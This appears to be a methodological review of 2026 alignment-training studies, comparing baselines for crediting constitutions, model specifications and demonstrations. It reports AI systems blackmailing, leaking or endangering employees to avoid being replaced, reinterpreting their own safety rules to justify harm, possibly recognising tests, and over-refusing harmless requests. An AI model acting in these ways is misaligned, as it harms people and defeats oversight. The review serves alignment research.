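In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built an unusually closely matched control. They adapted the method that Kutasov and colleagues used for Claude. Claude Opus 5 turned principles from a source document into scenarios for conversations and stories, and the researchers discarded the results it gave low scores.

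One source document was Claude's constitution, which has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. The other was a handbook on careful work, which another Claude model wrote to imitate the constitution's structure and tone. The handbook has 42 sections and about 21,000 tokens. Its section titles include "The four marks of careful work" and "Mistakes and spoiled work". It gives firm advice about method but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm, power, human oversight or AI.

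| | Constitution | Handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 18,281 | 18,289 |
| Tokens in advice conversations | 5.0 million | 4.9 million |
| Tokens in stories | 40.1 million | 40.9 million |
| Total tokens | 45.1 million | 45.8 million |

The researchers also matched the style of the two corpora. Claude's phrasing differed between them. For example, it used the opening "This assistant" at a rate of 60% in the handbook corpus and 11% in the constitutional one, so the researchers cut such phrases in the handbook corpus back to the constitutional rate. The subject matter still differed, as intended. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the two sets of stories scored 0.46, while two halves of the same set scored 0.92.

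They then trained an adapter on each corpus. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. Each adapter had about 213,000 parameters, compared with more than 4 billion in the model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the adapters on the base version of the model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and then attached them to the finished assistant. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

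### A control that was not inert

Lowet and Kurzeja tested how often the assistant gave harmful help when someone tried to misuse it. Neither corpus contained such attempts. The table also covers two other behaviors and averages the published scores over the three training runs. All scores are percentages, and credit is the reduction in the unwanted behavior, in percentage points. Lowet and Kurzeja instead reported each adapter's change from the assistant without an adapter.

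| Unwanted behavior | Untouched | Handbook | Constitution | Credit against untouched | Credit against handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, single prompts (four tests) | 34.9 | 47.6 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 44.7 |
| Harmful help, repeated tries (two tests) | 60.2 | 94.9 | 22.7 | 37.5 | 72.2 |
| Harmful help, long conversations (two tests) | 97.1 | 93.7 | 82.8 | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| Leaking embarrassing information | 39.3 | 41.4 | 1.6 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
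| Refusing harmless requests that look harmful | 76.4 | 58.8 | 80.1 | −3.7 | −21.3 |

In the first row, the constitution gets 31.9 points of credit when the baseline is the untouched assistant and 44.7 when it is the assistant trained on the handbook. The constitution-trained assistant is the same in both comparisons, so the extra 12.7 points come from the handbook. Training on the handbook made the assistant more likely to give harmful help, although the text doesn't advise it to.

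The last row measures overcaution, an unwanted side effect of safety training. The constitution seems to add very little overcaution compared with the untouched assistant, but a lot compared with the handbook-trained assistant, because handbook training made the assistant much less likely to refuse harmless requests.

In the long conversations, the untouched assistant already gave harmful help 97.1% of the time, so neither the handbook nor any other control could have raised the rate by more than 2.9 points.

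Lowet and Kurzeja compared the handbook's effect to earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, much as Fraser and colleagues had found with general-purpose instructions. They also considered whether the handbook adapter had simply learned to suppress refusals. If it had, applying the adapter with a minus sign should have made the assistant safer, but this also weakened safety. They concluded that the adapters had learned something about the style of generated documents from both corpora, and that this moved the assistant away from its earlier training.

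If the constitution adapter contains the same damage, the handbook is the better baseline for estimating the effect of the constitution's content, because the damage cancels out in the comparison. But the constitution's content might prevent some of the damage, and the handbook baseline would then include that protection in the constitution's credit. The untouched assistant is the right baseline for a developer deciding whether to use a constitution adapter they already have.

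### When the control helps

An average can hide large differences between tests. In one of the four single-prompt tests, the handbook reduced harmful help from 35.2% to 14.3%, so the constitution's credit was 30.5 points against the untouched assistant but 9.5 against the handbook. In another, the handbook raised harmful help from 56.0% to 95.6%, so the constitution's credit was 53.4 points against the untouched assistant and 93.1 against the handbook.

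Whether the handbook increases or reduces harmful help on a given test can depend on how the model is trained. Lowet and Kurzeja tried a second kind of adapter, which adds learned directions to the model's internal activity instead of changing its weights. With this adapter, the handbook increased harmful help by 12.9 points on the same test where it had previously reduced harmful help by 20.9 points.

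The second kind of adapter also changed the results for leaking. In these scenarios, the assistant handles a company's email and can leak embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Handbook training reduced leaking from 39.3% to 15.2%, and constitutional training reduced it to 1.5%. The constitution therefore gets credit for a reduction of 37.8 points when compared with the untouched assistant, but only 13.7 points when compared with the handbook-trained one.

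The handbook may have reduced leaking by making the assistant less competent. A response counted as a leak only if the assistant used a tool to send the information. With this adapter, the handbook lowered the assistant's score on a separate test of tool use from 78.3% to 44.9%, and the constitution lowered it to 49.7%. If the loss of skill explains part of the drop in leaking, comparing the constitution with the untouched baseline wrongly credits that part to the constitution, and comparing it with the handbook removes much of the error.

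The handbook also helped somewhat in an automated audit, in which one Claude model tested the assistant and another scored it from 1 (best) to 10 on each of six problems, such as encouraging a user's delusions. With the first kind of adapter, the average score was 6.3 for the untouched assistant, 5.5 with the handbook and 4.5 with the constitution. The constitution's credit is 1.8 points against the untouched assistant and 1.1 against the handbook. Using the handbook as the baseline therefore lowers the constitution's credit in this broader test of alignment, although it raises the credit for resisting most kinds of misuse.

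These figures all come from one small model. Lowet and Kurzeja found broadly similar results in three other model families, but the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent. They trained each adapter for those families only once.

### Subtracting scores and subtracting adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja used the handbook mainly to build a better defense. They subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter and attached the difference to the untouched assistant. Subtracting adapters can give very different results from subtracting the scores of two trained assistants, though the two are easy to confuse.

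Let W be the weights of the untouched assistant, C the change from the constitution adapter and K the change from the handbook adapter. If v is the share of misuse attempts that the assistant resists, then

credit against the handbook = v(W + C) − v(W + K),

gain from the combined adapter = v(W + C − K) − v(W).

The two would be equal if v changed in proportion to the weights, but a model's behavior rarely does.

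| Test | Credit against the handbook | Gain from the combined adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 44.7 | 30.9 |
| Long conversations | 10.9 | 30.1 |

For single prompts, the gain is smaller because the untouched assistant gave harmful help only 34.9% of the time, so no adapter can reduce that rate by more than 34.9 points. The credit can exceed 34.9 points because it is measured from the handbook model, which is less safe.

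In long conversations, the combined adapter gained about twice as much as the constitution adapter alone, which gained 14.3 points. This supports the researchers' view that the subtraction removes something unhelpful that the two corpora share, although the combined adapter's gain varied from 24 to 41 points between training runs. The combined adapter is useful to a developer who wants a safer assistant, but its gain can't be credited to the constitution because the comparison doesn't include a pipeline that used the handbook in place of the constitution.

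### A bundle of differences

The two corpora did not differ only in their source documents. Lowet and Kurzeja list several other changes, and the main ones are these:

- **The behavioral seed.** A single sentence guided Claude as it extracted principles. For the constitution, the sentence described behavior to counteract, an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". For the handbook, it described an assistant that gives practical help with everyday life.
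- **Excluded topics.** The handbook scenarios left out conflicts between people, trade-offs between competing interests and the coordination of other people's preferences. Each scenario came from a menu of 43 everyday subjects, such as cooking and home repair.
- **The number of principles.** Claude extracted 40 principles from the constitution and 25 from the handbook, because it could find fewer distinct principles of careful work. To compensate, it wrote 12 scenarios of each type for the handbook instead of 10.
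- **The story instructions.** The constitutional stories showed an AI character using psychological skills, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in hard conversations. The handbook stories described the process of doing a task.
- **The amount of training.** Every constitution adapter trained for the full 16 passes through its corpus, and every handbook adapter stopped early. The researchers decided when to stop by testing both kinds on constitutional documents, so that the handbook adapter would learn the shared style without fitting its own corpus too closely.

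The credit therefore belongs to a combination of factors that includes the constitution, the behavioral seed, the choice of topics and the length of training. The behavioral seed is especially important because it directed Claude toward the parts of the constitution about oversight, honesty and self-interest, and several of the tests measure related behavior. A different seed could have led Claude to emphasize other sections of the same constitution, with different effects on the assistant.

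Separating the effect of the source document from that of the seed would take two more corpora, one combining the constitution with the sentence about everyday help and the other combining the handbook with the sentence about extreme action. With all four combinations, a researcher could calculate one Shapley value for the document and another for the seed. The second new corpus might be awkward to produce, since a handbook that never mentions AI or power offers few principles to counteract a power-seeking AI.

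The handbook is also neutral about ethics in general, as well as about what is distinctive in Claude's constitution. Another ethical document might have had much the same effect as the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail in their test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. They thought that stories about psychological health were important, but could not rule out that any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work. Such stories, written without the constitution, would be a stricter baseline than a handbook about careful work.

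### Ordinary text and the claim that content matters more than structure

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a larger study, led by Desiree Cho, which appeared in July 2026 and used ordinary text as its control. Cho and colleagues midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on an even mix of documents based on Claude's constitution and high-quality pretraining data. The control model received only the pretraining data.

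To make the 394-million-token constitutional corpus, the researchers extracted 40 values from the constitution and sorted them into four groups, from most central to most peripheral. They then trained four constitutional versions of the model, two on the groups in that order and two on the groups mixed together. In each pair, only one version's documents included an explicit passage of reasoning.

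Cho and colleagues tested every version at three stages. At each stage, the constitutional versions blackmailed someone less often than the control in a scenario that gave the model a reason to do so.

| Stage | Reduction in blackmail (points) |
|---|---|
| After midtraining | 18.5 |
| After fine-tuning on examples of good answers | 18.7 |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems | 17.5 |

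Fine-tuning on good answers made every version, including the control, more likely to blackmail. The difference between the constitutional versions and the control hardly changed, so the constitution's credit stayed about the same. The constitutional versions also did better on safety questions at all three stages, but their advantages in tests with two rounds of pressure or conflicting values disappeared after the first fine-tuning.

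The order of the documents and the passages of reasoning generally had no lasting effect. Cho and colleagues concluded that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure. This is a fair summary of their results, but they measured the effect of content against a model with no constitutional documents and the effect of structure against a model trained on the same constitution in a different arrangement.

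The first comparison changes much more than the second. Its control lacked the constitution's values, but it also lacked generated documents and a large amount of discussion about how AIs behave. All of these contribute to the effect that the researchers attribute to content. In the comparison of structures, both sides include them, so they don't contribute to the measured difference. Changing the order of the documents is unlikely to have as large an effect as adding hundreds of millions of tokens of new material.

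The reasoning comparison is complicated because removing the reasoning passages also removed almost half of the text, reducing the documents from 257.6 million tokens to 136.8 million.

A neutral corpus would make the baselines more comparable. The researchers could use the same model to write the same types of documents about a subject with no bearing on AI values, and train a fifth version on them. If this version blackmailed 15 points less often than the control with ordinary text, only 3.5 points of the 18.5-point reduction measured after midtraining would be due to the constitution's content, and the other 15 would come from things such as style. If it instead blackmailed 10 points more often than that control, the content would be credited with a 28.5-point reduction.

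Lowet and Kurzeja's results for leaking suggest that using ordinary text as the baseline could give a constitution too much credit or too little, so a researcher cannot assume either. Their handbook reduced leaking by 24 points with one kind of adapter and increased it by 2 with the other.

A neutral corpus would still not show which part of the content matters. Another version of the experiment could train the model on generated documents about AI that take no position on how AI should behave. If blackmail fell by nearly as much, documents about AI would be enough to produce most of the reduction without the constitution's values.

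### Ordinary and opposite text in one experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used both ordinary and opposite text as controls. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter requires the dispatcher to choose a qualified crew, giving priority to the one with the fewest voyages that year. The rival aim is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a third only on ordinary text.

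They then fine-tuned all three on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the rival aim led to the same choice, so the models could not tell from the examples which to follow. They tested the models on cases where the two aims conflicted. The largest model they used, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after charter documents, 37% after ordinary text and 5% after profit documents. The charter documents therefore get credit for 53 percentage points when the baseline is ordinary text and 85 when it is the opposing profit documents.

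Baines and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning examples. The table shows the percentage of choices that followed the charter and the credit given to the charter documents in percentage points.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Ordinary text | Profit documents | Credit against ordinary | Credit against opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aims agree in all of them | 90 | 37 | 5 | 53 | 85 |
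| 2% favor the charter, the rest agree | 92 | 77 | 38 | 15 | 54 |
| 2% favor profit, the rest agree | 13 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| All favor the charter | 98 | 98 | 92 | 0 | 6 |

When all the fine-tuning examples favor the charter, the charter documents get no credit compared with ordinary text, because fine-tuning alone teaches the behavior. This resembles the case of a principle that matches the judge's default. But the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the model with charter documents succeeded 53% of the time and the model with ordinary text 19%, so the documents still get 34 percentage points of credit there.

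In the second row, the documents look much more important against the opposite baseline than against the ordinary one. After ordinary text, 164 examples favoring the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77%, but after profit documents they raised it only to 38%. Much of the 54 points of credit therefore reflects how much the profit documents weakened the effect of the new examples.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and even ordinary text did not give a stable baseline. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time after midtraining on ordinary text, as the amount rose from 5 to 190 million tokens. These rates show no obvious trend, so much of the variation may be chance. At 190 million tokens, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 75% of the time, so the documents get 32 points of credit over the 43% baseline.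 They would get 49 if the baseline had been 26%.

Some answers in the main experiment were also unreadable, and Baines and colleagues counted them separately. In the third row, 38% of the answers from the model with profit documents were unreadable, so its score of 0% does not purely reflect a preference for profit.

### How far the opposite moves the result

Comparing the constitution with opposite text measures how much a behavior changes when the documents' message is reversed, but not how much of that change comes from the constitution. Charter and profit documents produced results 85 points apart. Charter documents moved the model up 53 points from the ordinary baseline and profit documents moved it down 32, so it would be wrong to credit each with half the difference.

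The split was much less even in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of generated documents about AIs that behave well or badly. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had based the generated documents on some of these scenarios, and took the others from textbooks they had not used for the documents.

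| Training text | Bad choices, familiar questions (%) | Credit of good documents | Bad choices, new questions (%) | Credit of good documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 36 | 40 | 34 |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad AIs | 51 | 42 | 40 | 34 |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good AIs | 9 | | 6 | |

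On new questions, the documents about bad AIs made no difference, so the opposite and ordinary baselines give the same credit. The filtered baseline gives less than half as much. For that baseline, Tice and colleagues removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and repeated some of the rest to replace them. Ordinary text contains many descriptions of dangerous AIs, and removing them improves the model's choices even before good examples are added.

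The filtered model lacks both the good documents and ordinary discussion of AI. Comparing it with the model with good documents therefore shows how much better a developer would do by adding good examples instead of removing AI discussion, but does not isolate the effect of the good examples.

The order of the baselines also changed once all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning. The model trained on documents about bad AIs then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so the documents about good AIs got more credit against ordinary text than against their opposite.

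### Aligned and misaligned documents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. Each set of documents had about 340 million tokens. All three versions then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

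On questions close to the documents, the model with good documents did best, the one with no documents came second and the one with bad documents came last, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found.

The pattern was different in seven tests of conversation, including tests of deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The model with good documents and the model with bad documents scored similarly on five of them. The one with good documents did better on blackmail, and the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations. On every test, both models did at least as well as the one with no documents.

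A simple formula shows how the choice of baseline affects these results. Let s be the improvement that good and bad documents have in common, such as the effect of reading about AI safety at all. Let g be the additional improvement from the good message and b the harm from the bad one. Then

credit against no documents = s + g,

credit against opposite documents = (s + g) − (s − b) = g + b.

The shared effect s disappears from the second line. If the message makes no difference (g and b are both zero), the good documents get no credit when compared with their opposite, but they still get s when compared with no documents. OpenAI found something close to this on most of the conversation tests. The persona experiment on Qwen gave a similar result, with even training on the misalignment persona doing better than no character training.

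OpenAI's researchers suggested that both sets of documents had made alignment more salient to the models, which might have helped them learn good behavior from later training. They also said the documents might have made the models better at recognizing tests. In that case, s would measure an improvement in test scores and not in ordinary behavior.

The two sets could also have similar effects because each document describes an AI's choice and explains why the AI avoided the alternative. A story about a bad choice therefore also contains information about the good one. The opposite text is no more neutral than the maximum-distance baseline for images, which contains a lot of information about the original picture because it is built from that picture.

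On tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that invite cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The good documents therefore get roughly no credit on these tests against either baseline. Using both baselines is more informative than using opposite text alone, because an effect shared by the good and opposite documents could cancel out when the two are compared but would normally appear in the comparison with no documents.

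The model with no documents was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, so the shared effect s could include the effect of extra training on any text. OpenAI could test this with a fourth version trained on the same amount of ordinary text, and a fifth trained on generated stories about AIs doing routine work. If the fourth did as well as the first two on the conversation tests, the extra training would explain the improvement. If the fifth did as well but the fourth did not, the more likely cause would be generated text or the subject of AI.

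## Explanations, extra rules and demonstrations in a model specification

A developer who replaces a whole set of midtraining documents cannot tell which parts mattered, or how much the result depended on the later fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varied the parts and the fine-tuning separately. They used model specifications, which are the same kind of document as constitutions.

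Li and colleagues midtrain a model on generated documents that discuss the specification, including any reasons it gives for its rules. They then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the specification requires. Demonstrations alone don't show why the assistant acts as it does, so a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. The researchers expected the documents to influence which lesson it learns.

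### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In a small experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with different reasons for the same preferences. In one, the assistant values things that are affordable and easy to find, and in the other, it values things associated with America.

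They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification, and fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. They then asked both models about other subjects. The model with the affordability specification consistently preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transportation and fashion. The model with the America specification took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

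If each specification is the baseline for the other, the specification gets all the credit for the difference in values, because the demonstrations were identical. This comparison doesn't measure how much credit the demonstrations deserve, just as integrated gradients gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents but fine-tuned them only on general instruction data, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly. The cheese conversations therefore get credit when the baseline is a model trained without them, even though they contain nothing about art or politics.

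Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, reconstructing the parts that Li and colleagues had not released. They argued that the clearest evidence for the method would be an interaction, meaning that the two stages together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Let M be the documents and F the demonstrations. The interaction is

I = v(M, F) − v(M) − v(F) + v(none).

As in the invented pipeline, the Shapley value splits this amount equally between the two inputs.

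| Model | Interaction for affordability (points) | Interaction for America (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Granite | 8.4 | 6.2 |

The 95% intervals extend four to six points on either side, and seven of the twelve exclude zero, one of them barely. Baines and colleagues called the effects small and inconsistent for models of this size. They trained each version only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

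Demonstrations can get negative credit even when the interaction is positive. On OLMo, the model trained on the America documents was less pro-American with the cheese conversations than without them, so the conversations' leave-one-out credit is negative. The interaction is still 9.2 points because the conversations lowered pro-American answers more in the model without the documents, by over 9 points.

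### Dividing credit between the stages

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. The model handles a company's email, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's leaking scenarios. It can act harmfully to stop the company from replacing it, for example by putting an employee in danger. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations without tools. In the version shown here, the assistant wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

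| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions (%) | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations only | 48 | 14 |
| Documents and demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

The documents' leave-one-out credit is a reduction of 43 points on Qwen2.5 and 7 on Qwen3. The demonstrations' leave-one-out credit depends on d, the rate of harmful actions after training on the documents alone. Li and colleagues show d in a chart and report that neither stage alone came close to the combined result. The credits can be written in terms of d, in percentage points:

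| Credit | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, leave-one-out | 43 | 7 |
| Demonstrations, leave-one-out | d − 5 | d − 7 |
| Documents, Shapley | (111 − d)/2 | (61 − d)/2 |
| Demonstrations, Shapley | (15 + d)/2 | (33 + d)/2 |
| Total to be shared | 63 | 47 |

If d were 40% for both models, the documents would get 35.5 of the 63 points on Qwen2.5 but only 10.5 of the 47 on Qwen3. The documents get more Shapley credit than the demonstrations only if they work better alone, which requires d to be below 48% on Qwen2.5 and below 14% on Qwen3.

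Whether the stages reinforce or replace each other also depends on d. They reinforce each other if d is above 25% on Qwen2.5 or above 47% on Qwen3, because the documents then have a larger effect when demonstrations are added than they do alone. Even a strong interaction would not be joint necessity, where neither input works alone, because demonstrations alone reduced harmful actions on both models.

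The documents' credit on Qwen3 is small enough that measurement differences matter. When Baines and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues had released, they found 14.0% harmful actions with demonstrations alone and 10.7% with both stages. Those rates give the documents a leave-one-out credit of 3.3 points instead of the original 7. On Qwen2.5, the same check gave 44.6 points, close to the original 43.

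The written reasoning in the demonstrations also contributed. Li and colleagues found that, on both models, adding the documents before demonstrations without written reasoning reduced harmful actions more than adding written reasoning to those demonstrations.

Google DeepMind researchers used a similar two-stage method to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of positive traits. Demonstrations improved results on all four of their alignment tests, and documents helped on most, often adding to the effect of the demonstrations. But the documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. In early versions, the model could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The documents therefore get most of the credit if v measures recall, but may get little if it measures behavior.

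### More demonstrations and contrary ones

The credit given to the documents depends on how many demonstrations follow them. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models with the documents did better at every number of demonstrations, but on Qwen3 the gap nearly closed when the demonstrations included reasoning, because models with and without the documents both took almost no harmful actions. The documents' leave-one-out credit then falls almost to zero.

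Another way to measure the documents' contribution is to count the demonstrations they save. On Qwen2.5, models with documents needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to match the performance of models without them. On Qwen3, they needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations were plain and 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. These results come from one training run per condition.

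Baines and colleagues replaced some demonstrations with ones in which the assistant acted against the specification. The table shows the results for their training runs on Qwen2.5.

| Contrary demonstrations | Harmful actions without documents (%) | Harmful actions with documents (%) | Credit of documents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 6 | 38 |
| 2% | 65 | 31 | 34 |

The credit given to the documents hardly changes, but harmful actions become five times as common in the model trained on them. With 20% contrary demonstrations, that model's rate of harmful actions rose to 67%, about the same as with neither stage. A developer who looked only at the credit in the table could conclude that the documents still protected against harmful actions despite the contrary demonstrations.

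Later training of another kind can also remove the effect of documents. OpenAI found that the harm from training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason.

### A complete set of pipelines

Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiment, in which a charter competes with profit, includes models tested before any demonstrations, so it has every combination needed for a full calculation. Without demonstrations, many answers were unreadable, including 57% of those from the model trained on ordinary text. For the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, the table gives the percentage of readable answers that followed the charter.

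| Midtraining text | No demonstrations | Ambiguous demonstrations | Demonstrations that favor the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 45 | 90 | 99 |
| Ordinary text | 37 | 37 | 99 |
| Profit documents | 26 | 5 | 97 |

The ambiguous demonstrations, in which both aims agree, double how often the model follows the charter when they come after charter documents, but have no effect when they come after ordinary text.

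The next table gives the credits in percentage points. The baseline for the demonstrations is deletion throughout.

| Demonstrations | Baseline for the charter documents | Documents, leave-one-out | Documents, Shapley | Demonstrations, leave-one-out | Demonstrations, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Ordinary text | 53 | 30.5 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Ambiguous | Profit documents | 85 | 52 | 45 | 12 |
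| Favor the charter | Ordinary text | 0 | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| Favor the charter | Profit documents | 2 | 10.5 | 54 | 62.5 |

Changing the baseline for the documents also changes the Shapley credit of the demonstrations. When profit documents replace ordinary text, the credit of ambiguous demonstrations falls from 22.5 to 12. These demonstrations reduce charter-following from 26% to 5% after profit documents, and the Shapley value averages in that drop. The leave-one-out credit is 45 with either baseline because both pipelines it compares include the charter documents.

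Leaving out unreadable answers also affects the credit. If they counted as failures to follow the charter, the ambiguous demonstrations would get 39 points of Shapley credit rather than 22.5, measured against ordinary text. Much of that difference comes from the demonstrations teaching the model to answer in the required format. But leaving out unreadable answers could bias the result, because the cases a model answers readably may not be typical.

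An interaction this large also makes methods that add up separate effects less accurate. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a group of training steps as the sum of the effects of its individual steps. For ambiguous demonstrations with ordinary text as the baseline, the exact effects of the two stages add up to 98 points, but removing both stages changes the result by only 53.

Dividing credit between stages also doesn't separate explanations from demonstrations, because documents can contain examples. About half of Baines and colleagues' charter documents worked through a specific case. On a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the usual charter documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65% after ambiguous demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with the same amount of general description, the rate was 37%. So 28 of the 43 points credited to the documents depend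 on the worked cases.

### Explanations compared with subrules

Li and colleagues tested explanations more directly by writing three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long. They trained Qwen models on the same number of tokens for each version in both stages.

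They then checked the models' reasoning for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows the rates in percent and the resulting credits in percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse with bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Misuse with subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Misuse with explanations | 2 | 0 |
| Credit of explanations against bare rules | 18 | 6 |
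| Credit of explanations against subrules | 10 | 2 |

The explanations are credited with the whole reduction when the baseline is bare rules, which is 18 points on Qwen2.5 and 6 on Qwen3. When the baseline is subrules of equal length, they are credited with 10 and 2 points respectively. A developer could also get the remaining 8 and 4 points by writing more detailed rules.

Comparing a specification that explains its rules with one that only lists them tests the effect of deleting the explanations. The amount of training stays the same because the documents generated from the bare rules contain as many tokens, though they presumably repeat the same five rules more often. Replacing the explanations with subrules controls for the specification's length, but subrules also clarify the rules. An equally long account of the specification's drafting history would better isolate the effect of length.

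Explanations and subrules could also share credit, but calculating their shares would require the misuse rate x for a specification with both. On Qwen2.5, the Shapley credit of the explanations would be ½[(20 − 2) + (12 − x)], and that of the subrules ½[(20 − 12) + (2 − x)]. If the combination did no worse than explanations alone, x would be between 0 and 2, so the explanations would get 14 to 15 points and the subrules 4 to 5. On Qwen3, the same assumption would require x to be 0, giving the explanations 4 points and the subrules 2.

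Even bare rules may not be a neutral baseline. According to Li and colleagues, training on the bare rules introduced the misuse. If a model with no specification rarely misuses rules in this way, most of the explanations' credit is for undoing misuse that the bare rules caused, and the explanations would get less credit if that model were the baseline.

On the broader measure of harmful actions, both longer specifications did better than the bare rules on average over four training runs. The advantage of explanations over subrules is therefore clearest for policy misuse.

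### Explanations that made little difference

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from explanations. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, about avoiding harm, honesty, not gaming evaluations, favoring certain cheeses and being pro-American. The constitutions differed mainly in the reasons for the rules:

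- the bare version had no reasons;
- the assigned version had only the reason that the constitution assigns these rules to the model;
- the value-grounded version derived the other four rules from the pro-American one, so that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The bare version is a deletion baseline for the explanation. The assigned version is close to a neutral substitution, because the reason it gives has almost no content.

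After training with generated documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, the models almost always chose the favored cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited benefits to America. The explanation therefore gets credit for the reasons the models state.

Value grounding gets little credit for the model's conduct. On a test of harmful actions by AI agents, the value-grounded model took such actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. Reinforcement learning then rewarded all three models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and they became about equally harmful. About equally often, their outputs contained arguments that their rule against harm did not apply. These arguments resemble the policy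 misuse that Li and colleagues had reduced with explanations.

Several differences could explain the conflicting results. Khursheed and colleagues actively rewarded rule-breaking, whereas Li and colleagues did not. National interest may also be a less convincing reason to avoid harm than an explanation written for that rule. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution before the rewarded rule-breaking, so they could have missed a modest effect. Researchers could test whether the content of the explanation matters by re-randomizing it while keeping the rules the same.

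### Principles and demonstrations in Claude's training

Kutasov and colleagues concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seems to work best. Their main results use different baselines. The table gives rates as percentages of harmful actions and credits in percentage points.

| What the researchers added | Baseline | Rate without it | Rate with it | Credit |
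|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of correct actions | Original Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Reasoning about values within demonstrations | Demonstrations without the added reasoning | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | Original Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| A final rewrite of that advice | The same conversations without the rewrite | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| Constitutional documents and stories | A model without them | 65 | 19 | 46 |

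For the demonstrations in the first row, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use those means. For the second row, they generated the answers with an added instruction about values such as openness and respect for rules, then removed the instruction before training. The AI still acted correctly in every transcript, but it discussed its ethical obligations more.

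Of the five comparisons, this one comes closest to testing principles against demonstrations, because the situations and the correct actions stay much the same. A check with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the improvement. But the credit belongs to the reasoning in the answers, and a short paragraph of instructions produced that reasoning, not the full constitution.

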